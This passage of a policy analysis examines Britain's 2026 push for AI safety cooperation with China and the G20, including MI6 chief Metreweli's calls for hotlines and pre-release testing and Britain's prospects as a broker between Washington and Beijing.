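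This time she made specific requests. Lin quotes her as saying that Britain and China "need not agree on everything" but could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and the principle that people must stay in control. She said the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in managing AI's risks and opportunities. She also said China still posed a challenge to British security, and she announced no hotline or timetable for one (Europeans TODAY, *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks*, 2026).

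Some foreign coverage made the speech sound friendlier than it was. Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, told its Chinese readers that Britain "planned" to set up a hotline and an incident-reporting system with China. Sina stated in the headline of *英军情六处掌门人：事关AI未来，中国有重要话语权* (2026) that China had an important say in AI's future. Beijing does not appear to have responded officially.

Metreweli is hard to dismiss as naive about China, because her service spies on it. Her list mixes easy and difficult proposals. A hotline would reveal little, but Bucknall and colleagues would keep Western and Chinese testers from working together on weapons or cyber attacks. Metreweli did not say whether she wanted the two countries to test models together or only to agree that somebody should test them before release.

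She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release, to give defenders priority when a model is good at attacking computers, and to keep a person at the point of decision. The request for early testing, like Burnham's fourth principle, affects companies that publish their model weights more than others. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said. But she also praised Chinese laboratories for spreading accessible AI around the world.

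AISI would struggle to do much more testing without more money. Constantin (2026) reports in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* that Metreweli put AISI's share of global AI spending at 0.004%.

A British hotline to Beijing would let London ask about a Chinese incident directly instead of waiting for Washington to pass on what it had heard, but it would not make Britain a broker. The hotline is worth having even if the Compact fails, and it does not need the consent of the rest of the G20.

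### Whether an ally can be an honest broker

Beijing has good reasons to doubt that Britain is impartial. Britain belongs to Pax Silica and was the only European country to sign November's declaration on sensitive technology. Metreweli said MI6 works on AI with American partners and with the laboratories. British and American signals intelligence have been closely linked since a 1946 agreement that grew into the Five Eyes alliance. In May 2026 the head of GCHQ warned that the West had a narrowing window to stay ahead of China and Russia, according to Fortune (2026). That month, a British court convicted a border officer and a former Hong Kong trade official of spying on dissidents for China.

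Britain's position becomes more awkward as Washington restricts Chinese AI further. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). If Washington asked its allies to join the restrictions, Britain would have to either refuse its main intelligence partner or help restrict a country whose signature it wanted.

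But a mediator does not have to be neutral. Metreweli praised Qatar for making itself "indispensable to diplomacy". Qatar is a close American partner and hosts a large American air base, yet it mediated between the United States and the Taliban. Both sides may even prefer a mediator with influence over one of them, since it can press that side to keep its promises.

Britain lacks two of Qatar's advantages. The United States had no diplomatic relations with the Taliban, so it needed somewhere to meet them, but American and Chinese officials can call each other directly. It is also unclear whether Britain could press Washington to do anything about AI. AISI did regain its access, though no public account explains how much British lobbying contributed.

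Britain also has its own aims: it wants reporting and outside checks, which neither great power has promised to the rest of the world. That makes it an interested party, and Burnham might do better to say so. China and the United States could then bargain with Britain over what it wants, without having to pretend it was impartial.

### What consensus allows

Chatham House advised in December that Britain needs both Washington and Beijing on board. That is as much because the G20 works by consensus as because of the two countries' power. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued in September that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the contest with Beijing. A British text that appeared to protect the leading American companies would give China an easy reason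 to reject it.

In September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina under the American presidency, G20 members reached consensus on principles for emerging technologies, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The principles favour faster innovation, investment and economic growth, which governments that disagree about nearly everything else can support. The Compact requires more than that, but the meeting shows that an American administration hostile to global governance and a Chinese government that resents American controls can still approve the same text on technology.

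A G20 host can also go ahead without a member. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and most of the other leaders issued a declaration anyway. But a declaration on AI without the United States would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based, and one without China would leave out most of the other frontier developers.

Burnham hopes to do for AI what Gordon Brown did for finance, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by Politico. Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, brought governments together after the crash of 2008 to strengthen financial regulation. Every large economy was already suffering by then, so he didn't have to persuade anyone that the danger was real. Burnham has to ask governments to commit to sacrifices before a comparable disaster. He can point to recent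 cyber attacks, including one in November on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that he says was assisted by AI. He also told MPs that public and private bodies had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. These figures support his case for better defences more than his case for a treaty on AI systems that escape human control.

Enikos reports that Politico's analysis sees diplomatic risks for London, which must deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside its own government. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint a separate AI minister to his cabinet. When he told the MPs on 30 November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become so important, some of his more technical colleagues mocked him on WhatsApp. Britain's first task will be to get agreement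 on technical standards for developing advanced AI, using the four principles as a basis.

Standards are a sensible place to begin, since Bucknall and colleagues rated them as the safest area for rivals to work on together. But Enikos also calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and says Burnham hopes to unite the rich countries around common standards, which is a different plan from getting rivals to work together. A coalition of rich countries could move quickly without China, as people who put allies first would prefer. Britain would then have a stronger agreement with its friends, but it could not claim to be a broker between Washington and Beijing.

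Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have given a public answer to the Compact in the week after Burnham presented it.

### Talks without Britain

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should talk about AI, and in September they set up the dialogue and the incident channel. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes AI as a major topic for world leaders that month, first at the UN and then during Xi's three days at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

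The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, with Vladimir Putin. According to Sputnik, all three agreed that some uses of AI needed attention for security reasons. Sputnik is a Russian state agency with an obvious interest in showing Putin as a participant, and the wording it reports is not binding. So far the meetings have led to regular talks and a promise to share news of accidents. Washington and Beijing have not announced any limit on what companies may build, or any way to check compliance.

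The talks weaken the hawks' claim that any contact with Beijing on AI safety is a trap, because an administration so suspicious of global governance would be unlikely to enter one twice in a year. Hawks who wanted a narrow channel and firm export controls can say that they recommended roughly this. They can also still doubt Chinese promises, because China has not yet had to report anything embarrassing through the new channel. If a serious incident happens and Beijing doesn't report it, hawks will have their strongest evidence so far for those doubts.

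The talks do more damage to the case for Britain as a broker. Burnham can hardly offer to bring together two governments that have met three times since May, and each may prefer a private arrangement that does not have to satisfy Britain, India or Brazil. But the talks also give Britain political cover. A British minister who proposes an AI hotline with Beijing is asking for something Washington already has, and a senator who objected would have to explain why Britain should not have one too.

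The talks protect other countries only if Washington and Beijing choose to pass on what they learn, and they could collapse over Taiwan or trade. Britain could also try to fill this gap by asking both governments to send serious warnings to the rest of the G20, and AISI could help define which incidents warrant one. Neither power would have to open a laboratory to foreigners or accept a limit on its models. This would be far less than the Compact Burnham has described, and the two governments might still refuse, since each may want to keep its own accidents quiet.
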